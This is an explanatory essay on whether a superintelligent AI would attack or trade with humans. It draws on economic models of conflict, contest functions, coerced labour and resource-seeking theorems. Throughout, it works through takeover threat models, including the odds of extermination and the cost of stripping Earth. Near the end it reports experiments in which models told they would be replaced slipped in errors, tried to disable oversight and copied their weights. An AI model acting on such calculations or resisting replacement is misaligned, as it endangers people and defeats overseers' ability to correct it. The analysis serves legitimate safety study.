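# What conflict with humans would cost a powerful AI, and whether economic models of coercion apply to superintelligence

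## What it means for conflict to cost an AI resources

Wars use up lives, weapons and money, and they destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain. Economists and political scientists therefore regard war among humans as wasteful, because if both sides could foresee the outcome, they would usually do better to divide the stakes in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Some writers on artificial intelligence extend this reasoning to AI, arguing that a very capable AI with goals of its own would leave humans alone or trade with them because fighting them would use up more resources than it gained. Others reply that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat humans with so few resources that the loss would hardly affect its choice.

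On Twitter, the economist Garett Jones made a short version of the optimistic argument. He noted that the powerful already mostly trade with the powerless, despite enormous differences in power, and asked why a still more powerful party would behave differently. *AGI and war*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts this reasoning for the world as it is but argues that it will stop holding once machines can do human work. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has yet, and partly a result of writers using "cost" to mean several different things.

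### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. An argument that holds for AGI may therefore fail for superintelligence. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article that models conflict between humans and AGI, also classifies AIs by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems. Moderate-power systems might escape control but run a real risk of losing. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. The article's argument for peace concerns moderate-power systems, but Salib and Goldstein caution that even a superintelligence might not count as high-power if it still had something to gain from human work.

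A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) assumes a strict version of misalignment, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight. Such an AI need not hate anyone. In his example, it wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. It will get the zinc in whatever way uses the fewest of its resources, so the resources it would use in fighting matter to it even though it has no sympathy for humans.

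The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI with that advantage can win a conflict with humans. The rest of this section discusses how to frame the separate question of whether winning would be worthwhile for the AI.

### Five quantities

The cost of winning consists of the weapons, energy and computing power the AI uses to defeat human resistance, plus the risk that a counterattack destroys it. When humans fight each other, a large part of the cost is lives. In *Blood and robots*, a study of automated warfare, Gartzke points out that the theory of war rests on the claim that conflict is costly, and that this claim becomes weaker as machines reduce human casualties. An AI that fights with machines has no deaths on its own side, but it still has to build the machines.

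If the defeated survive, the winner must also spend resources controlling them. *AGI and war* says that the United States could perhaps conquer Mexico easily, but that occupying the country to extract value from its population would be extremely hard. An AI would have to monitor the surviving humans, since people who have built one superintelligence may build another. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects a misaligned superintelligence to be lethal, suggests in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from making a competitor. The burden of controlling survivors is therefore a poor argument for peace, because it discourages occupation but may encourage extermination. An AI that never attacked would also bear much the same burden if it shared the planet with free humans it did not trust.

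Fighting also destroys valuable things such as cities, factories and crops, and a retreating side may burn its own crops to deny them to the enemy. If the sides are fighting partly over people's work, that work is lost when those people die.

An AI in conflict with humans would also lose the benefits of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans supplying computing power in exchange for medical discoveries, which would end if one party killed the other. If the AI did every job better than humans, whether they still had anything to sell it would depend on comparative advantage (being the producer who gives up the least of other goods to make a particular good).

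Sparing humans has a different kind of cost. An AI that leaves humans alive on a habitable Earth forgoes resources such as land, metals and sunlight, and expands somewhat more slowly. This gives the AI a reason to attack, whereas the cost of fighting gives it a reason not to. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes killing that helps an AI take or hold power from deaths caused by its industry. In the second case, its industry may make the planet uninhabitable, and people die because keeping them alive would take more resources than the AI is willing to spend. An AI could therefore take power with almost no deaths and later kill everyone through construction work.

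Arguments go wrong when they use evidence about one of these quantities to draw a conclusion about another. A lethal pathogen that takes few resources to make would show that an AI could win with few resources, but not how much trade it would lose. If humans need only a sliver of the Sun's output, an AI would give up little by sparing them, whether or not they would be hard to defeat.

### Marginal cost, opportunity cost and the gain

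The marginal cost of conflict is the resources an AI gives up by fighting, beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose an AI has already built factories, robots and strong computer security to protect itself against rival AIs. Much of this would also be useful against humans, so the marginal cost of attacking humans includes only the additional machines and the additional wear on the old ones. An estimate that included everything the AI had already built would overstate this cost.

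Using a resource also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its best alternative use. In one of Thompson's models, an AI ignores humans who produce next to nothing because it has better uses for the energy, computing power and attention that stealing from them would take. Salib and Goldstein apply the same idea to labour, arguing that the more an AI can accomplish, the more it gives up with every minute or watt it spends on a lesser task.

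A more capable AI gives up more with each hour of computing that it diverts to fighting, but it also needs fewer hours. The opportunity cost of war therefore does not necessarily rise as an AI becomes more capable. If the value of an hour rises a hundredfold while the hours required fall a thousandfold, the opportunity cost falls to a tenth of what it was. We cannot determine from the idea of opportunity cost alone which of the two changes faster.

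An AI should compare the cost of conflict with what it would gain, not with its total wealth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would cost it about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks, because the fact that a payment is a tiny share of his wealth gives him no reason to make it.

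Pessimists less often mention that the low cost of an attack does not give an AI a reason to launch one. An attack that cost a billionth of the AI's yearly income would be a trivial expense, but if Earth's sunlight were the only gain, the first year's sunlight would cover less than half of that cost. The AI would recover the full cost in the third year. It might have other reasons to attack, including obtaining Earth's metals and protecting itself.

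### A decision rule

Salib and Goldstein state the test for an attack in words. What matters is whether the expected value of disempowering humans exceeds the expected value of continued cooperation, and an AI that was confident of winning could still fail that test. In symbols, the AI attacks if

p(1 − d)V − c > T

where V is the prize, meaning everything the AI would gain by taking what humans hold; p is its chance of winning; d is the share of the prize that the fighting destroys; c is the marginal cost of fighting; and T is the value of trading with humans instead. The cost of winning belongs in c, along with the cost of holding down any survivors. The cost of sparing humans sits inside V, because the land and sunlight that keep people alive are part of what the AI would gain by removing them. If peace would oblige the AI to guard against humans, that expense reduces T.

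To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of winning is 0.9, the cost of fighting is 20 and the value of trade is 30. If fighting destroys 30% of the prize (d = 0.3), the AI can expect spoils of 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. Subtracting the cost of fighting leaves 43, which is more than the 30 from trade, so the AI attacks. Now suppose fighting destroys 80% of the prize (d = 0.8), because most of the value was human work and the workers are dead or in revolt. The expected spoils fall to 18 and the attack yields −2, so the AI would do better to do nothing, and better still to trade. With the other numbers fixed, trade becomes the better choice once d exceeds about 0.44.

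The two values of d correspond roughly to the world before and after AGI as *AGI and war* describes it. Today most of the value of production goes to human labour and less to natural resources and physical capital, so a conqueror who kills the population destroys most of what is worth taking. Once AGI can do the same jobs, the value of human work falls to the cost of running the AGI. People then live off their property, which is much easier to steal than labour. A country could seize its neighbour's land, kill the inhabitants and replace them with copies of its own AGIs, with little loss of output. The post asserts that the value of labour will fall without estimating how far or how fast, and it leaves out physical damage, which defenders could increase on purpose. Still, d is the right variable to focus on, and Jones's observation about present-day states is evidence about a world in which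 d is high.

Holding T at 30 in both examples biases the comparison toward peace. If human work is worth little, conquest destroys little, but humans also have little to sell, so T should be lower too. If T dropped to 5 in the case where d is 0.3, the advantage of attacking over trading would grow from 13 to 38.

Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack at trivial cost and risk, would destroy almost nothing by doing so, and would gain little from trade. In the rule, p goes to 1 while d, c and T go to 0, so the AI attacks if V is greater than zero. They regard this case as remote. The AI would need weapons that cost almost nothing, leave the world's resources intact, and work too fast for humans to respond, even by destroying their own property.

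That description is too strict, however, because an AI can prefer war whenever the costs of fighting are smaller than the difference between the spoils and what it would gain from trade. In the first example, the AI ran a one-in-ten risk of defeat, lost three tenths of the prize and spent a further 20, yet still did better by attacking. The case for peace between humans and a strong but not omnipotent AI therefore depends heavily on the gains from trade, which Salib and Goldstein expect to be very large.

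### What the rule leaves out

Humans make no choices in the inequality, but in Salib and Goldstein's model of the present legal situation, humans and AIs each decide whether to attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If both hold back, each receives 3,000. If one attacks alone, the attacker receives 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each receives 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against nothing), so both attack and receive less than they would under peace. The figures are arbitrary, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. But the example shows that attacking can be rational for each side even when conflict leaves both much worse off. The parties might also negotiate, in which case they would look for a division inside the bargaining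 range, the set of divisions that both prefer to fighting, and T would no longer be a fixed number.

Treating V and T as lump sums also leaves out time, since trade brings benefits over time and an AI can postpone an attack until it is stronger. An AI that expects its chance of winning to rise has a reason to wait, and humans who expect the same have a reason to act early. In Thompson's models, patience matters a lot, because an AI that takes everything today leaves humans little reason to produce tomorrow. Depending on the model, humans can also punish theft, flee to a rival AI or withhold their output.

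The rule also assumes that the AI knows p, d and c. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, considers AI with broadly human capabilities and argues that failures of information are especially likely between such AI and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He also points to commitment problems, where neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain. An AI that is defeated may also lose more than the resources it spent on fighting. If the AI in the first example already owned assets worth 150 and would forfeit them by losing, a one-in-ten chance of defeat would lower the expected value of attacking by another 15, to 28, slightly less than the value of trade. The risk of losing its assets could do a good deal to restrain an AGI, but this restraint weakens as the AGI's chance of winning approaches certainty.

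Finally, the rule gives no weight to what happens to people. Soares considers an AI that is truly indifferent to them, and opens the post by asking whether it might let humans live because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. Under the rule, such an AI would spare humans only if its net gain from attacking were no greater than what it gets from peace. A little concern for humans could change its decision, and the less it would give up by sparing them, the less concern it would need.

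No existing AI system is the agent these models describe. Salib and Goldstein place today's systems in the low-power class, too weak for strategic competition with humans. Their example is GPT-4, an old system that its owner could switch off at once. They also mention Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous for public release because of its skill at exploiting security flaws. They cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The AI systems slipped errors into their answers, tried to disable oversight and copied what they took to be their own parameters to outside servers. These results are relevant to whether an AI would resist human control, but they can't be used to estimate any of the five symbols in a conflict with humanity as a whole. The evidence on that question consists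 mostly of formal models, comparisons with human wars and rough physical estimates.

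## How economists model fighting and forced labour among humans

The decision rule above treats an AI's chance of winning and its cost of fighting as separate numbers. In a real conflict, each side can usually improve its chances by spending more. Economists model this with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on fighting into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya mention uses ranging from tournaments and sports to lobbying and war in *Contest Functions*. Other economists have asked when an employer will force people to work instead of hiring them on terms they would freely accept.

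These models explain human behaviour. They assume that the two sides have roughly similar weapons, that employers need workers, and that guards cost money. We can replace these assumptions with ones that might fit a superintelligence and recalculate, but the results would follow from the formulas and would not be findings about AI.

### Contests and decisiveness

The best-known contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win something valuable, such as a monopoly licence, without producing anything. If one side spends F₁ on fighting and the other spends F₂, the first side wins with probability

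p = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, adds the convention that each side's chance is one half if neither spends anything. A side's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus what it spent. Economists also read p as the share of the prize a side gets, which suits conflicts that end in a division rather than total victory.

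The exponent m, which Hausken (2016) calls the "decisiveness or contest intensity parameter", determines how strongly an advantage in spending improves a side's odds. The odds of winning are the ratio of the two sides' spending raised to the power m. If one side spends 10 and the other spends 1, an m of 0.5 gives the bigger spender odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning. If m is 1, the odds are 10 to 1 and the chance is 91%. If m is 2, the odds are 100 to 1 and the chance is 99%. When m is close to zero, each side has about a 50% chance whatever it spends, and when m is very large, even a slight advantage in spending almost guarantees victory.

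Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so 10 against 1 gives the same odds as 1,000 against 100. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that economists had ignored an equally interesting family of formulas, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in spending. In these formulas, a lead of 900 units gives a much larger advantage than a lead of 9. A side that spends nothing also has some chance of winning, whereas in Tullock's formula it always loses to an opponent that spends anything.

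### Why the poorer side often gains ground

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger proportion of their resources into the conflict. He uses this to explain, among other things, why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor. In a 1992 article, Stergios Skaperdas studied the related problem of conflict and cooperation without property rights, where nobody can rely on a court to protect what they produce.

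An example shows why the poorer side fights harder. Suppose the richer side starts with 70 units of resources and the poorer side with 30. Each unit goes either into fighting or into production, where it adds one unit to a common pool of income. The contest function then sets each side's share of the pool. If m is 1, each side puts 25 units into fighting, because neither can then gain by changing its amount. Together they produce 50 units of income, and each takes 25.

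The two sides put the same amount into fighting because they face the same trade-off. A side that moves one unit from production to fighting loses its share of that unit's output but gains a slightly larger share of the whole pool. Neither the loss nor the gain depends on how much the side started with. The poorer side therefore matches its opponent, although this takes 25 of its 30 units and only 25 of the richer side's 70. Compared with peace, in which each side keeps its own output, the richer side loses 45 units and the poorer side loses 5.

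The poorer side does less well as decisiveness rises:

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's spending on fighting | Poorer side's spending on fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Richer side's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 55% |
| 4 | 38 | 30 | 23 | 9 | 71% |

When m is 2 or 4, the poorer side spends its entire 30 on fighting and would spend more if it could. The richer side can still increase its spending, and at m = 4 its share slightly exceeds the 70% of resources it started with. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

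Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in the laboratory. They ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox of power. This is some evidence that real people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts. It is not evidence about what happens when one side has much better weapons, since the paradox concerns unequal wealth.

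### If one side's spending were a million times as effective

Now suppose that each unit the AI spends on fighting does as much as a units of human spending. We replace F₁ in the contest function with aF₁ and solve for the amount the AI must spend to win with probability p:

F₁ = (F₂ / a) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/m)

If a is one million, m is 1 and p is 0.99, the AI needs to spend about a ten-thousandth of what humans spend. If humans spent $1 trillion on defence, the AI would need to spend $99 million. With m at 0.5 it would need about $9.8 billion, or about 1% of the human budget, and with m at 2 it would need about $10 million.

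An AI that already controls valuable assets may not accept a 1% chance of losing them, and reducing that risk could require much more spending. Suppose it will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of defeat. With m at 1, its million-to-one advantage in effectiveness gives it those odds only if it spends as much as humans do. With m at 2, it needs to spend only a thousandth as much. If the chance of winning depends on the difference in spending rather than the ratio, the extra safety requires even less spending. In the standard version of that formula, the AI only has to triple its lead to cut its risk of defeat from 1% to one in a million. How much a cautious AI must spend therefore depends heavily on the shape of the contest function, and there is no record of wars between humans and superintelligences from which to estimate it.

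The AI and the humans would also adjust their spending on fighting in response to each other, as the two sides do in the paradox of power. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit of resources and humans start with 99, and let m be 1. If both sides' spending is equally effective, the AI puts its whole unit into fighting and humans spend 9. Humans then produce 90 units and keep 81, while the AI takes 9. The AI goes from having 1% of the resources to having 10% of the income, but humans still hold most of the income.

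If the AI's spending on fighting is a million times as effective as humans' spending, the AI spends only 0.05 units on it. Humans spend about 50, which is half of everything they have. The two sides produce 50 units between them, and the AI takes 99.9% of that. Humans still fight harder, as Hirshleifer's reasoning would lead us to expect of the losing side, but the extra effort no longer protects them. Among humans, fighting harder works because a unit spent by the poor buys about as much force as a unit spent by the rich.

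The figure of one million is an assumption, since nobody has measured *a*, and *a* could differ between kinds of attack. An AI might be a million times better than humans at breaking into computers but only a few times better at moving soldiers or machines across an ocean. The calculation shows how the cost of winning would fall if *a* were large, but not whether any AI could achieve such a large *a*. It also leaves out negotiation, which is central to the political scientist James Fearon's model of war.

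In the last example, nearly all the AI's income comes from human production. Such an AI would have a strong interest in keeping humans productive, and it might do better to control their work directly than to fight them over what they produce.

### When employers pay for force

Forced labour was very common for most of human history. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) cites an estimate by the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, of more than 12.3 million present-day forced labourers. Private employers in industries such as farming, mining and domestic service coerced about two thirds of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model to explain when employers use force and how much.

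In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer meets a worker who has no wealth. The employer decides how much to spend on "guns", their word for any means of coercion, including guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour him. He also offers a contract that sets out what the worker will receive, including any punishment, if the work succeeds or fails. The worker can refuse and leave, but the employer will hurt her before she gets away. If her life elsewhere is worth ū to her and the employer's force takes away g, leaving is worth ū − g. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and working harder makes success more likely.

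Force therefore saves the employer money by making the worker's alternatives worse. If leaving was worth 10 to her and the threat of violence reduces this to 6, he only needs to offer a job worth 6. Employers in this model choose contracts that pay a wage when the work succeeds and give nothing, or a punishment, when it fails. Each additional unit of force lowers the wage for success by one unit. If the worker succeeds 80% of the time, that unit of force saves the employer 0.8 on average, so he keeps adding force until the last unit costs him 0.8.

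Employers therefore use more force on people whom they want to work harder. Suppose each additional unit of force costs 0.1 times the amount already in use. An employer will then use 4 units of force on a worker who succeeds 40% of the time and 8 units on one who succeeds 80% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive several results from this connection between force and effort.

A higher price for the product leads to more coercion. When a successful harvest is worth more, the employer wants more effort from the worker. More effort makes success more likely, so the employer would have to pay the success wage more often and gains more from using coercion to reduce it. For the same reason, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. One would expect the opposite in an ordinary labour market, where productive firms often share some of their gains with their workers.

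Employers use less force on workers who have better alternatives. Such a worker is more expensive to satisfy, so the employer settles for less effort from her. He then pays the success wage less often, so force saves him less. A worker who can run away to a nearby city therefore benefits both from having a better alternative and from her employer spending less on making it worse.

Labour scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, output falls and its price rises, which encourages employers to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce. But scarcity also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which discourages force. The net effect depends on the gap between the value of a worker's output and the value of her alternatives. Suppose a plague raises the value of her output from 20 to 24. If it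 also raises the value of her alternatives from 8 to 15, the gap shrinks from 12 to 9 and coercion falls. If her alternatives improve only from 8 to 9, the gap grows to 15 and coercion rises.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why the population declines of late medieval and early modern Europe had opposite effects in different places. In Western Europe, the Black Death probably greatly improved serfs' alternatives, and serfdom declined. In Eastern Europe, cities were fewer and weaker and Western buyers wanted Eastern crops, so the falling population coincided with a "second serfdom". Scarcity of workers can also discourage coercion if employers must pay for guards before they know whether they will find workers, because some of the guards will then not be needed.

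Coercion makes people work harder in this model, but it always lowers the combined welfare of the employer and the worker. Force is an inefficient way to transfer value from the worker to the employer, and an employer who can use it very easily may demand so much effort that the harm to the worker exceeds the value of the output. Workers respond by investing in skills they could use elsewhere and neglecting those useful only to their present employer. They may even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment, since less productive workers suffer less coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is one reason why forced labour is common in work that requires effort and rarer in work that requires skill and care.

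### Prosecutions of workers in nineteenth-century Britain

Before 1875, British workers who broke an employment contract committed a crime under Master and Servant law. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) used prosecutions under this law to test the claim that employers coerce more when labour is more valuable. They used changes in the prices of industrial products to identify when demand for labour rose. Because these price changes came from outside the local labour market, they could treat them as a cause of changes in prosecutions and not a result. Prosecutions rose when higher prices increased the demand for labour in the textile, iron and coal industries.

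They also found that after Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions, and wages there began to respond more strongly to changes in the demand for labour. This suggests that the threat of prosecution had been holding wages down. But in Naidu and Yuchtman's account, workers also received some insurance, because those who could not easily leave could commit to contracts with lower but steadier wages. The law was therefore not a pure transfer from workers to employers.

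The evidence for the rise in prosecutions is only moderately strong. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced all the regression tables in the original article and then varied the analysis. The results weakened when the team compared Master and Servant prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, which would also rise if the courts became busier. They also weakened when the team allowed for events that affected a whole region in a given year. The findings held up in 50% of the checks, and the test statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, averaged 74% of their original size.

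### If human labour lost its value

In all these cases, employers used force because they wanted the work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer can always employ no one at no cost, so he will never spend more on force than the worker's output is worth. If machines reduce the value of that output from 100 to 1, he will spend at most 1 on force. As the value of human labour falls to zero, so must spending on coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not consider this case. They assume throughout that a worker's output is worth more than her alternatives, which is reasonable for a plantation or a mine.

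Coercion could still increase along the way. If machines compete with humans everywhere, they reduce both the value of a person's work to a coercive employer and the value of her alternatives. Suppose the value of her output falls from 20 to 16, while that of her alternatives falls from 15 to 6. The gap doubles from 5 to 10, so the employer will use more force. An economy that still needed some human workers, but gave them few other ways to live, might therefore be more coercive than today's.

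Cheaper guards also encourage coercion, as long as human work retains some value. A superintelligence might be able to watch everyone closely using few resources, which could let it dictate how hard people work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if an employer could do this, the amount of force he used would no longer depend on the price of output or on workers' alternatives. In their model, better alternatives protect workers from force only when employers have to motivate people they cannot fully control.

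But the model leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive. Even if guarding were free, a captor would lose by keeping workers whose output is worth less than their food. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day, her food costs 20 and guarding her costs 30. Her captor gains 50 a day. If automation reduces the value of her output to 15, he loses 5 a day even when guarding her is free. A captor who wanted only her labour would then have no reason to feed her. The same applies to a bandit who lives on what his victims produce, a relationship that Mancur Olson and Peter Leeson have modelled.

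In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer gains and loses nothing when a worker leaves, so an employer with no use for a worker would have no reason to kill her rather than let her go. An AI might still kill people for other reasons, such as wanting their land.

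## Two formal models of an AI that takes resources

Models of forced labour would not apply to an AI that wanted land, metals or sunlight but had no use for human workers. Two formal models deal with such an AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask whether an AI that does not care what happens to humans would leave their part of the universe alone. The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, treats power over others as something an AI has to use resources to gain, and works out how much of it the AI would acquire.

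Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to make an older, informal argument precise. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any highly capable AI would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. Among its critics, Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone, while others expected AIs to cooperate with humans because trade is profitable.

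### Regions and lunches

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, every region is in some state, and the AI chooses an action for it. Some actions need resources, which the AI must divide among the regions, and some produce new resources. Resources can include energy, matter, technologies, and the means to travel through space. The AI gives each region's final state a score, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

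An AI is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. It would then act there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if the AI gets back everything it puts in and something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later produces more than it took. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

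They prove three theorems about when the AI will take these lunches:

- Theorem 1: Suppose the AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. The AI loses nothing by eating the lunch, although it may also gain nothing.
- Theorem 2: Suppose the resources from the lunch also let the AI achieve a higher score elsewhere than it could without them. Then all of its best plans take resources from the region.
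- Theorem 3: Suppose the AI does care about the region, but the most it could lose there is smaller than what it would gain elsewhere. Then all of its best plans still take resources from the region.

The most the AI could lose in a region is the difference between its scores for the region's best and worst states. Suppose this difference is 5, and the AI can achieve a score of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources. If those resources would raise the score elsewhere to 108, the AI takes them, even if it has to ruin the region to do so. If they would raise it only to 103, Theorem 3 does not apply, but the region may still be unsafe. The AI would hold back if it had to ruin the region to get the resources, since it would lose 5 to gain 3. But it would take them if doing so lowered its score for the region by only 1. The AI's preferences about a region therefore protect it only from damage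 that would lower the AI's score there by more than the resources would raise its score elsewhere.

The theorems cover less than one might expect. An AI "takes resources" whenever it does anything in a region that yields new ones, so buying zinc from humans counts, just as seizing it does. A "cheap lunch" must return everything the AI puts in, at every step. A war that used up a thousand missiles would not qualify, even if the winner could build ten thousand more with the spoils. The AI might still choose that war, since it always follows the plan with the highest score, but we can't tell from the theorems when it would.

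### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s weighted by how much the AI cares about that region.

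If the weight on the human region is zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the AI burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. Suppose the human region starts as 1010 and the only other region, which has a weight of 1, starts as 0000. If the AI left the human region alone, it would have to burn two of the other region's bits to turn the remaining two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can turn all four of the other region's bits into 1s, for a score of 4.

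We can work out what happens in the same example if the AI cares about the human region:

| Weight on the human region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXXX | 1111 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1X1X | Three 1s and one X |
| Above 1 | 1111 | One 1 and three Xs |

The human region never ends as it began. When the weight is low, the AI uses the region as fuel. When the weight is high, it puts energy into the region, but only to fill it with 1s. If the people living there wanted 1010, they would never get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI that cares about the human region is still dangerous unless it wants roughly what humans want for it. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's. They take this assumption from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky and do not derive it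 from the model.

### Energy on Earth and energy elsewhere

To apply the model to the real world, we need to know whether an AI would gain more resources from Earth than it would use in collecting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, and that plants and other living matter store about another 10⁸ joules per square metre. They think it implausible that collecting this energy would use more resources than it provided, given how easily humans have extracted a surplus from the same environment.

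The stored energy equals only about ten days of sunlight. An AI that planned to stay for centuries would therefore gain far more from covering the land with solar panels than from burning the forests, and the panels would leave people without farmland. But these figures for available energy don't include the effort needed to collect it against human opposition. Human experience is a poor guide to that effort, because humans collected their surplus from plants, animals and coal seams, none of which could organise a defence.

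Tipler argued that an AI could find much more energy beyond Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI might find it easier to cool computers in space or collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but they point out that it could do this and still strip Earth. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one must argue that it would lose more than it gained by stripping Earth as well.

This reply holds for an AI with resources to spare, but an AI with few machines has to decide where to send them first. Suppose each robot could collect 10 units of energy a year in the asteroid belt and 3 on Earth. The AI would send all its robots to the belt. As it built more robots and used up the best sites there, the yield from an additional robot might fall to 2, and Earth would become the better destination. Energy elsewhere can therefore delay an attack on Earth without preventing it. In the model, a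 delay has no value to the AI or to humans, because only the final state counts. The delay might matter a great deal to people alive at the time, or to people who could use it to prepare.

An AI would also leave Earth alone if it had no use for more resources, since Theorem 2 applies only if having more improves its score. Earth's small share of the available resources is a separate question, and it matters most for an AI that cares a little about humans.

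### Humans as part of the scenery

The AI is the only decision-maker in this model. Humans are part of the state of their region, and the model can represent their resistance only through its effect on what the AI's actions there achieve and what resources they use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only if the AI has some general way of predicting how they will respond.

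The division into regions weakens human resistance further, because what happens in one region depends only on its own state and the AI's action there. Humans can destroy the machines that the AI sends into their region, but they cannot strike its factories elsewhere. A defeated AI would therefore lose only what it had committed to the attack. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a crude way to model the AI's death, which is to remove all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but their theorems do not include it.

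The same assumption removes a reason for war. Humans who are left alone cannot interfere with the AI's other regions, so they cannot threaten it by building a rival superintelligence. The model therefore leaves out human retaliation, which might deter an AI from attacking, and the AI's fear of humans, which might lead it to attack. It only compares the resources an AI can extract with the resources it must use, and it assumes perfect knowledge of both.

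Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the AI to trade only as long as trade yields more than force. They consider trade a reasonable expectation if the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, they expect it to rearrange the human region in whatever way yields the most, with little regard for whether people can still live there. The model makes this conclusion precise but does not specify how powerful an AI must be before force yields more than trade. A reader who thinks that fighting humans would consume a great deal of the AI's resources can accept every theorem and still deny that the AI would gain more by taking Earth's resources than it would use up.

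### Replies to the region model

The blog post *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* originally described instrumental convergence as proven within a toy model. One commenter objected that instrumental convergence can't be proven because it is not a mathematical fact. The commenter argued that researchers can only build toy models in which it occurs, and must then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter still expected it to occur in a wide range of models. The author agreed to change the wording.

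The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticizes the theorems at greater length in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He finds the theorems about indifferent AIs plausible but unsurprising, since we already knew that an AI that cared nothing for humans would treat them badly. He compares this to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning. An argument that AI threatens humanity's survival requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorem about AIs that do care about humans shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as any sensible decision-maker does.

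He also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight on the human region. Designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and they could easily choose a high one, so that the AI would move resources *into* the human region. As the example above shows, this would save the region from being burned but not from being remade. Thorstad's other suggestions might help prevent the remaking. For instance, designers could have the AI multiply an action's value by its estimate of the probability that humans would judge the action not to be catastrophic. A plan worth 100 to the AI would then count for only 1 if that probability were 1%.

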